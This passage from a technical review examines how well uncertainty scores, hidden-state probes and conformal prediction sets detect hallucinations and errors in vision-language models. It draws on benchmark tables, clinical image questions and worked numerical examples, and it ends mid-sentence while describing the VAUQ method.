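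- how far the state lies from the most similar states of earlier mentions
- how much of the image's imprint has faded since the description began
- how undecided the word choice still is at a late layer

The method ranks the mentions by each of the four signals and adds the ranks. It labels the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, then trains a logistic regression on the hidden states to tell the two groups apart. It repeats the fit for ten rounds, relying mostly on the classifier's own ranking but keeping a 20% weight on the four signals to prevent drift. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC rises from 0.78 for the summed ranks to 0.91 for the fitted probe.

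Wang and Lai's label-free probe reaches 90 to 94% of the score of a linear probe trained on real labels. Both work best at 40 to 60% of the network's depth, whereas Li and colleagues use the last layer and Mann and colleagues favour late ones. These studies use different tokens and tasks, so the best layer for one kind of probe doesn't tell us the best layer for another. Although the probe is called label-free, Wang and Lai used 1,160 annotated images to choose the layers.

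The most useful comparison is with plain self-judgement. After the model mentions an object, this method prompts it separately, without the description, to say whether the object is in the image, and reads the probability of "yes". This is close to P(True) applied to one fact at a time. COCO and AMBER in the table are sets of annotated photographs.

| AUROC | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO / AMBER | Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO / AMBER |
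|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Asking the model | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| Both combined | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.95 |

Asking the model works better than the probe in all four cases, and combining the two improves on asking alone by only 0.01 to 0.02. However, the models still answer "yes" for 38% to 56% of the objects they hallucinated. The probe places 68% to 82% of these errors among the 35% of mentions it ranks as riskiest, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the models also affirm. The hidden states therefore contain information about the image that the model's "yes" doesn't reflect.

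The effect on the final descriptions is modest. At the same number of refusals, the four models that Wang and Lai tested let through 22 fewer hallucinations in total on COCO (95% interval 6 to 39) and 8 fewer on AMBER, though the AMBER difference could be due to chance.

Any probe on long descriptions also has to beat a very simple baseline, the position of each word, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), word position alone had an average AUROC of 0.80 across six VLMs, compared with 0.81 for the best of seven scores computed from the models' probabilities, attention or hidden states.

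To measure how much those scores depend on position, they deleted the sentences before an object in one test and replaced them with uninformative text in another. Position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in the two attention-based scores.

Chen and colleagues tested only untrained scores, but a trained probe could also learn to rely on position, and the signal in *CLOSE* probably fades more as a description gets longer. Position can't fully explain the score of Wang and Lai's probe, though. Their probe scored 0.92 on Qwen3-VL-8B, while position alone scored 0.74 in Chen and colleagues' test, which used different images.

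### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In a text study, Farquhar and colleagues saw the probe's score fall on questions from a new dataset. Li and colleagues found no such fall on VLMs. Their probe trained on the popular version of POPE performed similarly to probes trained on each dataset separately.

This may be because the POPE versions have the same form and differ only in the choice of absent objects. A probe that had learned to detect disagreement between the model and a supplied answer would also work wherever answers were supplied, which was almost everywhere in that study. Such a probe would have much less to detect in a system where the model writes every answer itself.

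Mann et al. and Kogilathota et al. both split their data at random, so neither study tests a probe on an unfamiliar dataset. Wang and Lai's method refits the probe after every 100 images. In one trial, they began with examples from AMBER and then moved to 100 images from another benchmark, MMBench. With an extended list of object names, the number of hallucinations fell from 77 to 3. The whole system produced that result, including the separate question to the model, so it can't be credited to the probe alone.

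Researchers can also use the image to make the training of labelled probes more demanding. BICR, covered in a later section, contrasts answers given with the image against answers given with a blank one. Other probes are meant to distinguish recognition failures from knowledge gaps.

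## Model size, accuracy and the vision encoder

In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, P(True) improved from the 2-billion-parameter models to the largest ones, and probe studies found that the best layer to probe varies between architectures. Results for one model may therefore not hold for a larger one or one with a different design. Two studies that examine size directly disagree about its effect. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models consistently have better uncertainty estimates, while *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect of size depends on the model family. Much of the disagreement comes from their different measures of uncertainty.

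### Prediction sets

Azad and colleagues use conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a score. The set contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance, say 90%. A more uncertain model needs larger sets to reach that rate, so they use the average set size to measure uncertainty.

The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so these studies use multiple-choice questions. It also needs calibration questions with known answers. For each of these, one computes a score from the probability that the model gave to the right option $y$:

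$$s(x, y) = 1 - P(y \mid x).$$

This is the LAC score, short for "least ambiguous classifier". With $n$ calibration questions and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For a new question, the set contains every option with a score of at most $\hat q$.

Suppose a model gave the right option these probabilities on nine calibration questions: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores from 0.05 to 0.90. With an allowed error rate of 20%, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.75, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25.

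Now the model must read an electricity meter and choose between 4817, 4317, 4811 and 4311. If it gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the prediction set contains the first two. Allowing a 30% error rate would lower the threshold to 0.55 and leave only 4817. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this trade-off to filter out low-confidence answers to visual questions.

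The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest old score.

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each question. If glare leads the model to give the wrong reading, 4317, a probability of 0.97, the prediction set contains only 4317. Conformal prediction allows for a certain share of such errors but can't identify them, just as semantic entropy can't when all ten samples agree on a misreading.

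### Set sizes by model and task

Azad and colleagues tested sixteen models with readable token probabilities on six multiple-choice datasets. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, with an allowed error rate of 10%. AI2D has questions about school science diagrams, MathVision has math problems with figures, and WorldMedQA-V has medical exam questions with clinical images. The table gives the average set size over three scoring functions for five model families, from the smallest model to the largest.

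| | InternVL3 1B / 2B / 8B | Gemma 3 4B / 12B / 27B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B / 72B | LLaVA-1.5 7B / 13B | Molmo 1B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2.2 / 1.7 / 1.6 | 2.8 / 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 2.5 / 1.7 |
| AI2D | 2.9 / 2.3 / 2.1 | 3.3 / 2.9 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 3.5 / 3.4 | 3.5 / 2.4 |
| MMMU | 3.6 / 3.3 / 3.0 | 3.7 / 3.6 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 3.5 | 3.7 / 3.9 | 4.2 / 3.5 |
| WorldMedQA-V | 4.9 / 4.3 / 3.9 | 4.7 / 4.3 / 4.1 | 4.3 / 4.1 | 4.8 / 4.6 | 4.7 / 4.5 |
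| MathVision | 4.9 / 4.5 / 4.4 | 4.9 / 5.1 / 4.6 | 4.4 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 5.1 | 5.0 / 4.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 9.0 / 8.3 / 7.4 | 8.5 / 8.0 / 8.2 | 8.8 / 8.0 | 9.1 / 8.9 | 8.9 / 8.6 |
| All six | 4.6 / 4.1 / 3.7 | 4.6 / 4.4 / 4.1 | 4.3 / 4.1 | 4.9 / 4.8 | 4.8 / 4.2 |
| Accuracy, all six (%) | 40.0 / 51.1 / 56.8 | 41.9 / 49.9 / 54.3 | 43.0 / 55.5 | 32.4 / 35.8 | 35.5 / 48.3 |

In every family, the average set size over all six datasets falls as the models grow, which is the basis for the paper's claim that larger models "know better what they do not know". But the sets are still large on MMMU-Pro. Its questions have up to ten options, and a model guessing at random would need nine of them to reach 90% coverage. InternVL3-1B needs 9.0, and the best model in the study needs 7.4. MMMU-Pro also makes up about a third of each overall average because its questions have more options.

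The trend is also weaker than "consistently" suggests. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has 24 times as many parameters as the 3B model, but its prediction sets are larger on MMMU and AI2D. The choice of scoring function causes both exceptions. On MMMU, the 72B model's sets are slightly smaller than the 3B model's with LAC (3.0 versus 3.1) but larger with adaptive prediction sets (APS) (3.8 versus 3.3).

APS scores an option by adding up the probabilities of all options that are at least as likely:

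$$s(x, y) = \sum_{y' :\, P(y' \mid x) \ge P(y \mid x)} P(y' \mid x).$$

This makes the sets of confident models larger than they need to be. If a model usually gives the right option nearly all the probability, most calibration scores are close to 1, and so is the threshold, say 0.995. For a new question with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003, the running sums are 0.97, 0.99, 0.997 and 1. The set includes the second option although its probability is only 0.02. On ScienceQA, for example, InternVL3-8B's average set has 1.0 options with LAC and 2.8 with APS, while coverage rises from 92% to 99%, well above the 90% target.

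The paper defines its third scoring function, a margin score, as the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is the same for every option of a question. Each set would then contain either all the options or none, and 90% coverage would require an average set size close to the full number of options. InternVL3-8B's margin sets average 1.0 options on ScienceQA, so the code must have used a different formula.

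Azad and colleagues also report the entropy of the option probabilities and treat low entropy as a sign of good uncertainty estimates, which is a mistake because an overconfident model also has low entropy. Gemma 3 4B has a mean entropy of 0.18, about what a model would have if it gave one option 95% and another 5%, but it is right only 42% of the time. InternVL3-8B has a higher mean entropy, 0.61, and is right 57% of the time. Gemma's average set of 4.6 options is among the larger ones because its probabilities are a poor guide to the right option.

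### Models that hide their probabilities

Conformal prediction needs a number for each option, which Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 don't provide. Azad and colleagues substituted stated confidence, asking both models to write out a likelihood for each option.

Azad and colleagues tested the substitute on GPT-4o-mini, which provides both kinds of number. The correlation between the two averaged 0.29 over five datasets and was 0.04 on MMMU-Pro. The mean gap was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the agreement moderate to strong, which fits some of the rank correlations (0.71 on MMMU and 0.66 on ScienceQA) but not the average.

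The guarantee holds even with a weak substitute, because the calibration step works with any score. A weak substitute only makes the sets larger or less informative, so set sizes from written likelihoods depend on the quality of the substitute as well as on the model.

In the tables for this test, GPT-4o-mini and Claude each have the same set sizes, coverage and accuracy on all six datasets. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is 62% throughout, although it was 72% on ScienceQA and 26% on MMMU-Pro in the main experiment. One dataset's figures, or pooled figures, may have been copied into every column. Only Gemini's values differ by dataset, with LAC sets ranging from 2.8 options on AI2D to 9.1 on MMMU-Pro. The test therefore can't support a conclusion about size or quality among commercial models.

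### Thresholds carried to another dataset

Azad and colleagues set the APS threshold on one dataset and tested it on another to see how the method handles questions unlike those used for calibration. Average coverage fell only slightly, from 93.5% on the same dataset to 92.8% on different ones, and they conclude that the method generalises well.

Individual pairs look worse. A threshold from MMMU-Pro gives only 83% coverage on MMMU and on the medical questions. A threshold from ScienceQA gives 100% coverage on MMMU-Pro, but APS thresholds from easy questions lie close to 1 and let almost every option into the set. A set of all ten options always contains the correct answer but is not useful. The published table gives the coverage of each pair but not the set sizes, which would show whether that happened here.

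### The conformal study of 2024

The first large conformal benchmark of VLMs came to a nearly opposite conclusion. Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on five datasets. They added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question for a total of six options, and averaged the set sizes from LAC and APS. Their main claim is that accuracy and uncertainty do not go together. Six of the ten models in their main table show this:

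| | Language model | Accuracy (%) | Set size | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Vicuna-13B | 72.9 | 2.36 | 0.065 |
| Monkey-Chat | Qwen-7B | 71.3 | 2.93 | 0.051 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Vicuna-7B | 70.8 | 2.41 | 0.071 |
| CogAgent | Vicuna-7B | 67.3 | 2.52 | 0.049 |
| MobileVLM V2 7B | Vicuna-7B | 67.0 | 2.79 | 0.110 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-7B | 62.7 | 3.07 | 0.035 |

Monkey-Chat ranks second of the ten models in accuracy but ninth in set size. Qwen-VL-Chat has the lowest accuracy and the largest sets, but the best calibration. Kostumov and colleagues conclude from such cases that ECE is unsuitable for estimating uncertainty, but a better reading is that ECE and set size measure different things. Qwen-VL-Chat's ECE is low because its confidence, which is often low, roughly matches its accuracy. Its sets are large because it often can't separate the right option from the wrong ones.

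They found that set size changed little between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-v1.6 but dropped clearly at 34B. The Yi-VL series also improved from 6B to 34B, while the MobileVLM series did not, although its accuracy changed. They suggest that uncertainty falls only when the language model becomes much larger.

The two conformal studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The ten models in the 2024 study are within ten points of one another in accuracy, and the correlation between accuracy and set size, calculated from the published averages, is −0.54. Azad and colleagues' sixteen models span 24 points, and the correlation is −0.94. When models are close in accuracy, other differences between them can more easily affect how they rank by set size.

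### Eight methods on clinical images

Fazla and colleagues judged uncertainty scores by AUROC and calibration error instead of set size. Their 1,680 multiple-choice questions, each with two to five options, are split equally among eight types of medical images, including MRI, CT, X-ray and histopathology (tissue under a microscope). Twelve models answered each question ten times at temperature 0.6, with the options in up to four orders, and the majority answer was used as the model's final answer.

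Three of the eight methods use the probabilities of the generated tokens, and the simplest of these uses only the probability of the chosen option letter. Two methods measure agreement among the samples. One of them is semantic entropy, with the samples grouped by option letter. Two others convert each sampled reply into a vector with a separate text encoder and measure how spread out the vectors are. The last, PRO, computes entropy from the probabilities of the sampled replies.

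| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, letter probability | AUROC, semantic entropy | ECE, letter probability | ECE, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
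| Molmo-7B | 33.9 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.0 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The probability of the answer letter ranks among the best methods on all twelve models except Molmo-7B. It needs only one pass, and sampling adds little, as on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Averaging over all the generated tokens does worse, probably because the models wrote a short reply around the letter.

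With the best method for each model, AUROC rises with model size in the Qwen, LLaVA and Molmo families and falls slightly in MedGemma, a family trained for medical use. PRO's calibration error falls greatly with size for MedGemma and Molmo and rises slightly for Qwen2.5-VL. Fazla and colleagues report a larger increase for Qwen, from 0.13 to 0.20, but the smallest Qwen model in that comparison is from the older Qwen2-VL generation, so the increase may reflect the change of version as well as size.

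To measure calibration, Fazla and colleagues had to convert the eight scores to confidences, since most of them are not probabilities. They rescaled each score so that its 99th percentile on 1,000 other questions became 1. The score for the letter probability is its negative logarithm. If the 99th percentile is 5, a letter with a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.69, which rescales to 0.14 and so counts as a confidence of 0.86. The raw probability of 0.5 would have been a sensible confidence. Some of the poor calibration of the best-ranking score may therefore come from the conversion. Kostumov and colleagues used the option probabilities directly on general questions and got calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.12.

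### Why the scores get worse where the model does

Fazla and colleagues' main finding is that the scores are better when the model is more accurate. When they split the results of the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by imaging type, it was right on 69% of MRI questions, where the scores also worked best. It was right on only 34% of endoscopy questions and 32% of histopathology questions. On these two types, no method had an AUROC much above guessing (the letter probability's was close to 0.60), and calibration error was around 0.40. Switching from MRI to histopathology changed the quality of a given method's scores more than switching methods did.

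The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight imaging types was at least 0.5 for 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and there were exceptions, such as Molmo-7B's letter probability, where the correlation was −0.50. The link between accuracy and calibration error was weaker, with a correlation of −0.5 or lower for 52 of the 96 combinations.

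On multiple-choice questions, part of this is unavoidable. Imagine a model that knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, guesses blindly among four options on the rest, and always knows which of the two it is doing. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$. All its wrong answers are guesses, but some of its right answers are lucky guesses, and no score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. With lucky and unlucky guesses tied, its AUROC is

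$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - k)}{a} = \frac{a + k}{2a}.$$

This gives 0.93 at an accuracy of 69% and 0.65 at 32%. So even a model that knew exactly which answers it didn't know would score only 0.65 on questions as hard for it as histopathology was for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The observed value of nearly 0.60 is not far below that. The calculation is rough, because the real questions have between two and five options and real models often rule out some of them without knowing the answer.

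The low AUROC is partly due to testing on questions that the model mostly guesses, but guessing doesn't explain the calibration error of 0.40 on histopathology. A model that guesses among four options should have a confidence of about 25%, and a score can express that. The calibration error is therefore a failure of the scores or of the way the study converted them.

Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are not a reliable safeguard in cases where the model struggles. For a hospital, that conclusion holds whatever the cause, because if a third of the answers are right and the score can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, the system has to pass nearly every answer to a clinician.

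### When the right option is missing

Exam questions always include the right answer among the options, but questions in a clinic may not, so Fazla and colleagues tested two changes to the options. In one version, they added "None of the options is correct" and left everything else in place. In the other, they replaced the right answer with this new option, which made it the right answer.

Adding the option lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 points and barely changed calibration for most models. Replacing the right answer cut accuracy by 12 to 33 points. The table also shows how the replacement changed the average uncertainty from the letter probability, on the rescaled range from 0 to 100.

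| | Accuracy (%), original → right option replaced | Change in average uncertainty | AUROC for flips, option added / right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2 → 9.5 | −1.9 | 0.81 / 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0 → 31.4 | +2.4 | 0.80 / 0.65 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5 → 16.2 | −0.8 | 0.86 / 0.58 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0 → 13.0 | −0.8 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9 → 1.6 | −28.3 | 0.69 / 0.66 |
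| Molmo-72B | 35.2 → 8.2 | +0.6 | 0.87 / 0.77 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3 → 11.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.0 → 30.7 | +0.6 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

On ten of the twelve models, average uncertainty changed by less than three points while accuracy fell sharply. Molmo-7B became much more certain even as its accuracy fell to 1.6%. That is far below chance, so the model must have almost never chosen the "none" option.

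The way a model spreads probability over the options may explain why the uncertainty doesn't rise. Suppose it gives the right option 0.60 and two wrong options 0.30 and 0.10. When "none" replaces the right option, the model gives "none" only 0.08, and the two wrong options share the rest in the same three-to-one ratio. The leading wrong option now has 0.69, which is more than the right option had. Scores based on the options depend only on how probability is divided among the options listed, so they can show low uncertainty when the right option is gone and "none" gets little probability. Fazla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

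The scores also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's letter probability falls from 0.64 to 0.48. On Molmo-7B it falls from 0.49 to 0.18, so the few right answers tended to have higher uncertainty than the wrong ones. A model that rarely chooses "none" probably has little confidence when it does.

Uncertainty on the original question is more useful. The last column of the table shows how well the letter probability on the unchanged question predicts which initially right answers will flip to wrong. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranges from 0.67 to 0.87 when the new option is added to the existing ones, and from 0.58 to 0.77 when it replaces the right answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, disagreement among samples was on average about five times as high for answers that flipped after the option was added as for all initially right answers.

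The result makes sense for the added option, since an answer chosen by a narrow margin is easier to displace. With a single pass on the original question, a system can flag right answers that a slightly different list of options might overturn. The prediction is weaker in the harder test, where some methods did worse than chance on MedGemma-27B, and Fazla and colleagues do not consider it reliable enough to flag individual answers.

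### Size or accuracy

Size and accuracy rise together within most families, so comparing models within a family can't separate their effects. Comparing models from different families helps a little. Across the thirteen open models in Azad and colleagues' published averages whose listed sizes are not in doubt, set size has a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy and only −0.37 with the logarithm of the parameter count. This excludes the two GPT models and Llama 4 Scout, whose listed sizes look unreliable. Across the eleven open models of Fazla and colleagues, the AUROC of the letter probability similarly has a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy and 0.40 with size.

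These samples are small, and models from one family are not independent, but individual pairs of models show the same pattern. InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B have similar accuracy (57% and 56%), but InternVL3-8B has smaller sets on average (3.7 against 4.1) with a ninth of the parameters. InternVL3-2B, with 51% accuracy, has the same average set size as Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Prediction sets would shrink as accuracy rose even if the models got no better at recognizing their errors. Suppose a model gives every question the same three probabilities, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, and its first choice is right 50% of the time and its second 42%. Its sets need two options to reach 90% coverage. If further training makes the first choice right 92% of the time, and the model always gives that choice a probability of 0.90, one option is enough. The average set size has halved, but both versions have an AUROC of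 0.5 because neither can tell a hard question from an easy one. Smaller sets therefore show that the model's top choices contain the right answer more often. They are not enough on their own to support Azad and colleagues' claim that the model is better at recognizing its errors.

AUROC is closer to that claim, but on multiple choice it also rises with accuracy because lucky guesses become rarer. ECE can rise or fall, depending on whether confidence and accuracy move by the same amount. The three measures can therefore rank the same models differently, as they did for Qwen-VL-Chat in 2024. In the clinical study, the larger Qwen2.5-VL models have a better AUROC and a slightly worse calibration error with PRO.

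Accuracy does not fully explain the differences between models either. LLaVA-v1.6-34B and MedGemma-27B are similar in size and equally accurate on the clinical questions, at about 39%, but the letter probability has an AUROC of 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.55 for MedGemma, with calibration errors of 0.21 and 0.53. Something in their training or design must account for the gap. When choosing a model, the parameter count is a poor substitute for testing accuracy and the chosen score together on the intended task.

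### Why model families can't isolate the vision encoder

The vision encoder could plausibly explain the remaining differences, since it determines which details of the picture reach the language model. Comparing existing models can't show whether it is responsible, because they differ in almost every other way too. In the table from Kostumov and colleagues, LLaVA sends the output of a CLIP encoder (a network trained to match images with captions) through a small connecting network to Vicuna. Qwen-VL uses a different version of CLIP, compresses the image to 256 vectors and passes them to Qwen-7B. Each model's developers also used their own training data.

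CogAgent, MobileVLM V2 7B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B all use Vicuna-7B as their language model, but their calibration errors vary from 0.049 to 0.110, which covers most of the range across all ten models. The language model alone therefore doesn't determine how well calibrated the probabilities are.

Monkey-Chat and Qwen-VL-Chat are closer to a controlled pair. Both use Qwen-7B, but Monkey accepts images up to 1344 by 896 pixels, compared with 448 by 448 for Qwen-VL-Chat. Monkey is nearly nine points more accurate and has slightly smaller sets, but its calibration error is higher (0.051 against 0.035). On OODCV, a dataset of counting questions with unusual images, Monkey's accuracy is 16 points higher, and its calibration error is 0.119 against 0.037. The larger images could have made Monkey overconfident, but this comparison can't establish that because the models also differ in their training and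 in how they process images, which Monkey splits into segments in its own way.

A proper test would start from one language model, attach different encoders in turn, and train every combination on the same data in the same way. Researchers built the Prismatic and Cambrian model families this way to find out which encoders give the best accuracy. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) went further, using one recipe to train all 210 combinations of 70 vision encoders and three language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They averaged each model's performance over eleven benchmarks and used the results to test low-compute ways of predicting which encoder will work well.

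There seems to be no published study that swaps the encoder in this way and also measures uncertainty, though one may exist. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that the choice of encoder strongly affects what a model hallucinates. For example, a model with an encoder trained on text recognition hallucinated much less on tasks about text in images than on other tasks. The paper measures how often errors occur, not whether an uncertainty score catches them. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images, reports calibration both for vision encoders used on their own and for whole VLMs. But an encoder with a simple classifier on top is a different system from a VLM that answers in words, so the difference between their calibration errors doesn't isolate the encoder's contribution to the VLM's uncertainty.

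Yang and colleagues have announced that they will release their trained models, which would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. But their recipe first trains only the connecting layer and then trains it together with the language model, so models that started from the same language model end up with different versions of it. The models saved after the first stage would allow a stricter comparison, though they would probably be less accurate.

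The other complication is accuracy. A better encoder raises it, and set size and AUROC would then improve for the reasons already described, even if the model's misreadings were as confident as before. Suppose a model with one encoder misreads 200 of 1,000 meters and shows no doubt in 150 of those cases. With a better encoder, it misreads 100 and shows no doubt in 90. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the share of misreadings that an uncertainty score would miss rises from 75% to 90%. To detect this, a study would have to count confident misreadings separately from other errors for each encoder.

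## Tests with the image removed or altered

To test whether an uncertainty score depends on the image, it is simpler to keep the model fixed and change the image than to compare encoders, because a better encoder also changes accuracy. If adding noise to the image, replacing it with a description or removing it barely changes the score, the score probably reflects the question more than the image.

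### Calibration before and after visual training

Text methods could also fail on VLMs regardless of the image, because visual training usually changes the language model's weights, which might spoil the probabilities these methods use. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unveiling Uncertainty* on LLaVA, which learns to use images in two stages. The first trains only the connecting layer, so the language model keeps its text-only weights. The second trains the language model as well. They compared the two stages for the 7B and 13B versions, and compared Qwen-VL with its chat version, on seven sets of questions about images. They used the probabilities of the answer options as confidence.

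ECE fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in nine, and Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration is roughly stable. But ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 19 of the 21 cases before the second stage and above accuracy in 17 afterwards. The table averages over the three pairs of models.

| Before → after | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE |
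|---|---|---|---|
| All seven sets | 50 → 63 | 41 → 70 | 0.13 → 0.10 |
| ScreenShot (stills from films) | 62 → 79 | 53 → 83 | 0.20 → 0.07 |
| MathVerse (maths problems with diagrams) | 25 → 26 | 23 → 45 | 0.07 → 0.18 |

On film stills, accuracy rose along with confidence, but on diagrams, confidence nearly doubled while accuracy stayed the same. The second stage seems to teach models to answer questions about pictures confidently, whether or not they can read the picture.

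They also gave the finished VLMs text-only exams and compared them with the language models they were built from. ECE averaged 0.105 for the text models and 0.107 for the VLMs across four pairs of models and five exams. Visual training therefore doesn't seem to damage the probabilities on text, and a score that fails on images probably fails for another reason. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, though, because LLaVA-7B is 15 points more accurate than its text model on CommonsenseQA, which is more than training on images should add. The test also covers only calibration on multiple choice, not how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones.

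### The same content as a picture and as words

Chen and colleagues also replaced images with descriptions written by GPT-4V and asked the LLaVA models the same questions. The models were much more confident with the description than with the picture after the first stage, but only slightly more confident after the second. The comparison covers confidence but not calibration, so it can't show whether the increased confidence with pictures was justified.

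The IsoBench comparison by Xuan and colleagues partly addresses this. Most models there were less accurate with images than with text but stated about the same confidence. Together, the two studies suggest that trained VLMs are about as confident with a picture as with equivalent text, although they understand the picture less well. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and different kinds of confidence.

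A third test in *Unveiling Uncertainty* asked about the habits of an organism that the model had to identify from a picture, a description or both. The researchers added noise to the pictures at several levels and supplied the description one sentence at a time. Noisier pictures tended to produce higher uncertainty, and each added sentence lowered it, whether uncertainty was measured by option probabilities or by semantic entropy. So the scores do depend on the image, at least on average and when the damage is noise. But the test had no control with irrelevant sentences, so part of the drop from adding text could come from the longer prompt. The test also didn't measure whether the scores identified wrong answers.

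### How the question alone can produce a confident answer

An average response to noise says little about the cases in which the image and the question pull in different directions. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana and the question asks for its colour. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, one can write the model's odds as

$$\ln\frac{P(a \mid v, q)}{P(b \mid v, q)} = \ln\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(b \mid q)} + \Delta(v),$$

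where $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, and $\Delta(v)$ the shift that the image causes. Say that from the question alone the model gives "yellow" 0.999 and "green" 0.001, odds of 999 to 1. The photograph multiplies the odds of "green" by ten. The odds of "yellow" are now about 100 to 1, and its probability is 0.99.

The encoder worked correctly here, and the image shifted the odds in the right direction, but not enough to overcome the prior. If we draw ten samples, all ten will be "yellow" about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), giving a semantic entropy of 0. Sampling draws from the final distribution, which already combines the prior and the image, so it can't show that the image was evidence against "yellow". In the misread meter example, the image vectors themselves were wrong, but the samples look the same in both cases.

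A right answer can even appear more uncertain than a wrong one. If the photograph had made "green" twice as likely as "yellow", the model would have answered correctly with an entropy of 0.64, compared with only 0.06 for its wrong answer, "yellow".

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, tested four scores from text models on ViLP, a benchmark that pairs each question with images that fit common knowledge and images that contradict it. The scores were token entropy, stated confidence, semantic entropy, and EigenScore, which measures how far the hidden states of several samples spread. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, all four did substantially worse on the contradicting images. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on images that fit common knowledge and 0.48 on those that contradicted it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the values were 0.68 and 0.45. Mean token entropy therefore appears to transfer well from text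 on ordinary images, but it is no better than guessing when the image contradicts the question's usual answer.

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, give a different explanation for unanimous wrong answers, which is that the image vectors are too confident. To measure this confidence, they converted each image vector from the last layer into probabilities over words and averaged the entropies. Among the wrong answers to ViLP's contradicting images, they compared the 20% with the lowest average entropy to the 20% with the highest. With ordinary sampling, only the second group had high semantic entropy. Adding noise to the images raised semantic entropy in the first group too.

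The rise in semantic entropy was small, averaging between 0.08 and 0.16 across two benchmarks and two models, and was statistically significant in three of the four cases. With ten samples, one dissenting answer raises semantic entropy from 0 to 0.33, so even the largest average rise amounts to about one extra dissenting answer in every two questions.

Results on ViLP can't show which explanation is right. Huy and colleagues call its contradicting images ambiguous, but a sharp photograph of a green banana isn't ambiguous, and the benchmark is meant to expose language priors. Their measure of visual confidence is also indirect, because VLMs usually aren't trained to predict words at the image positions. A more informative test would remove the image and check whether the wrong answer stays the same. If it does, the question produced it; otherwise, the model probably misread something in the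 image.

### Measuring how much the image adds

VAUQ makes a comparison of this kind for every answer. It first computes $H$, the mean token entropy of the answer. It then hides the part of the image that the answer seems to rely on and recomputes the entropy for the same answer. The score is

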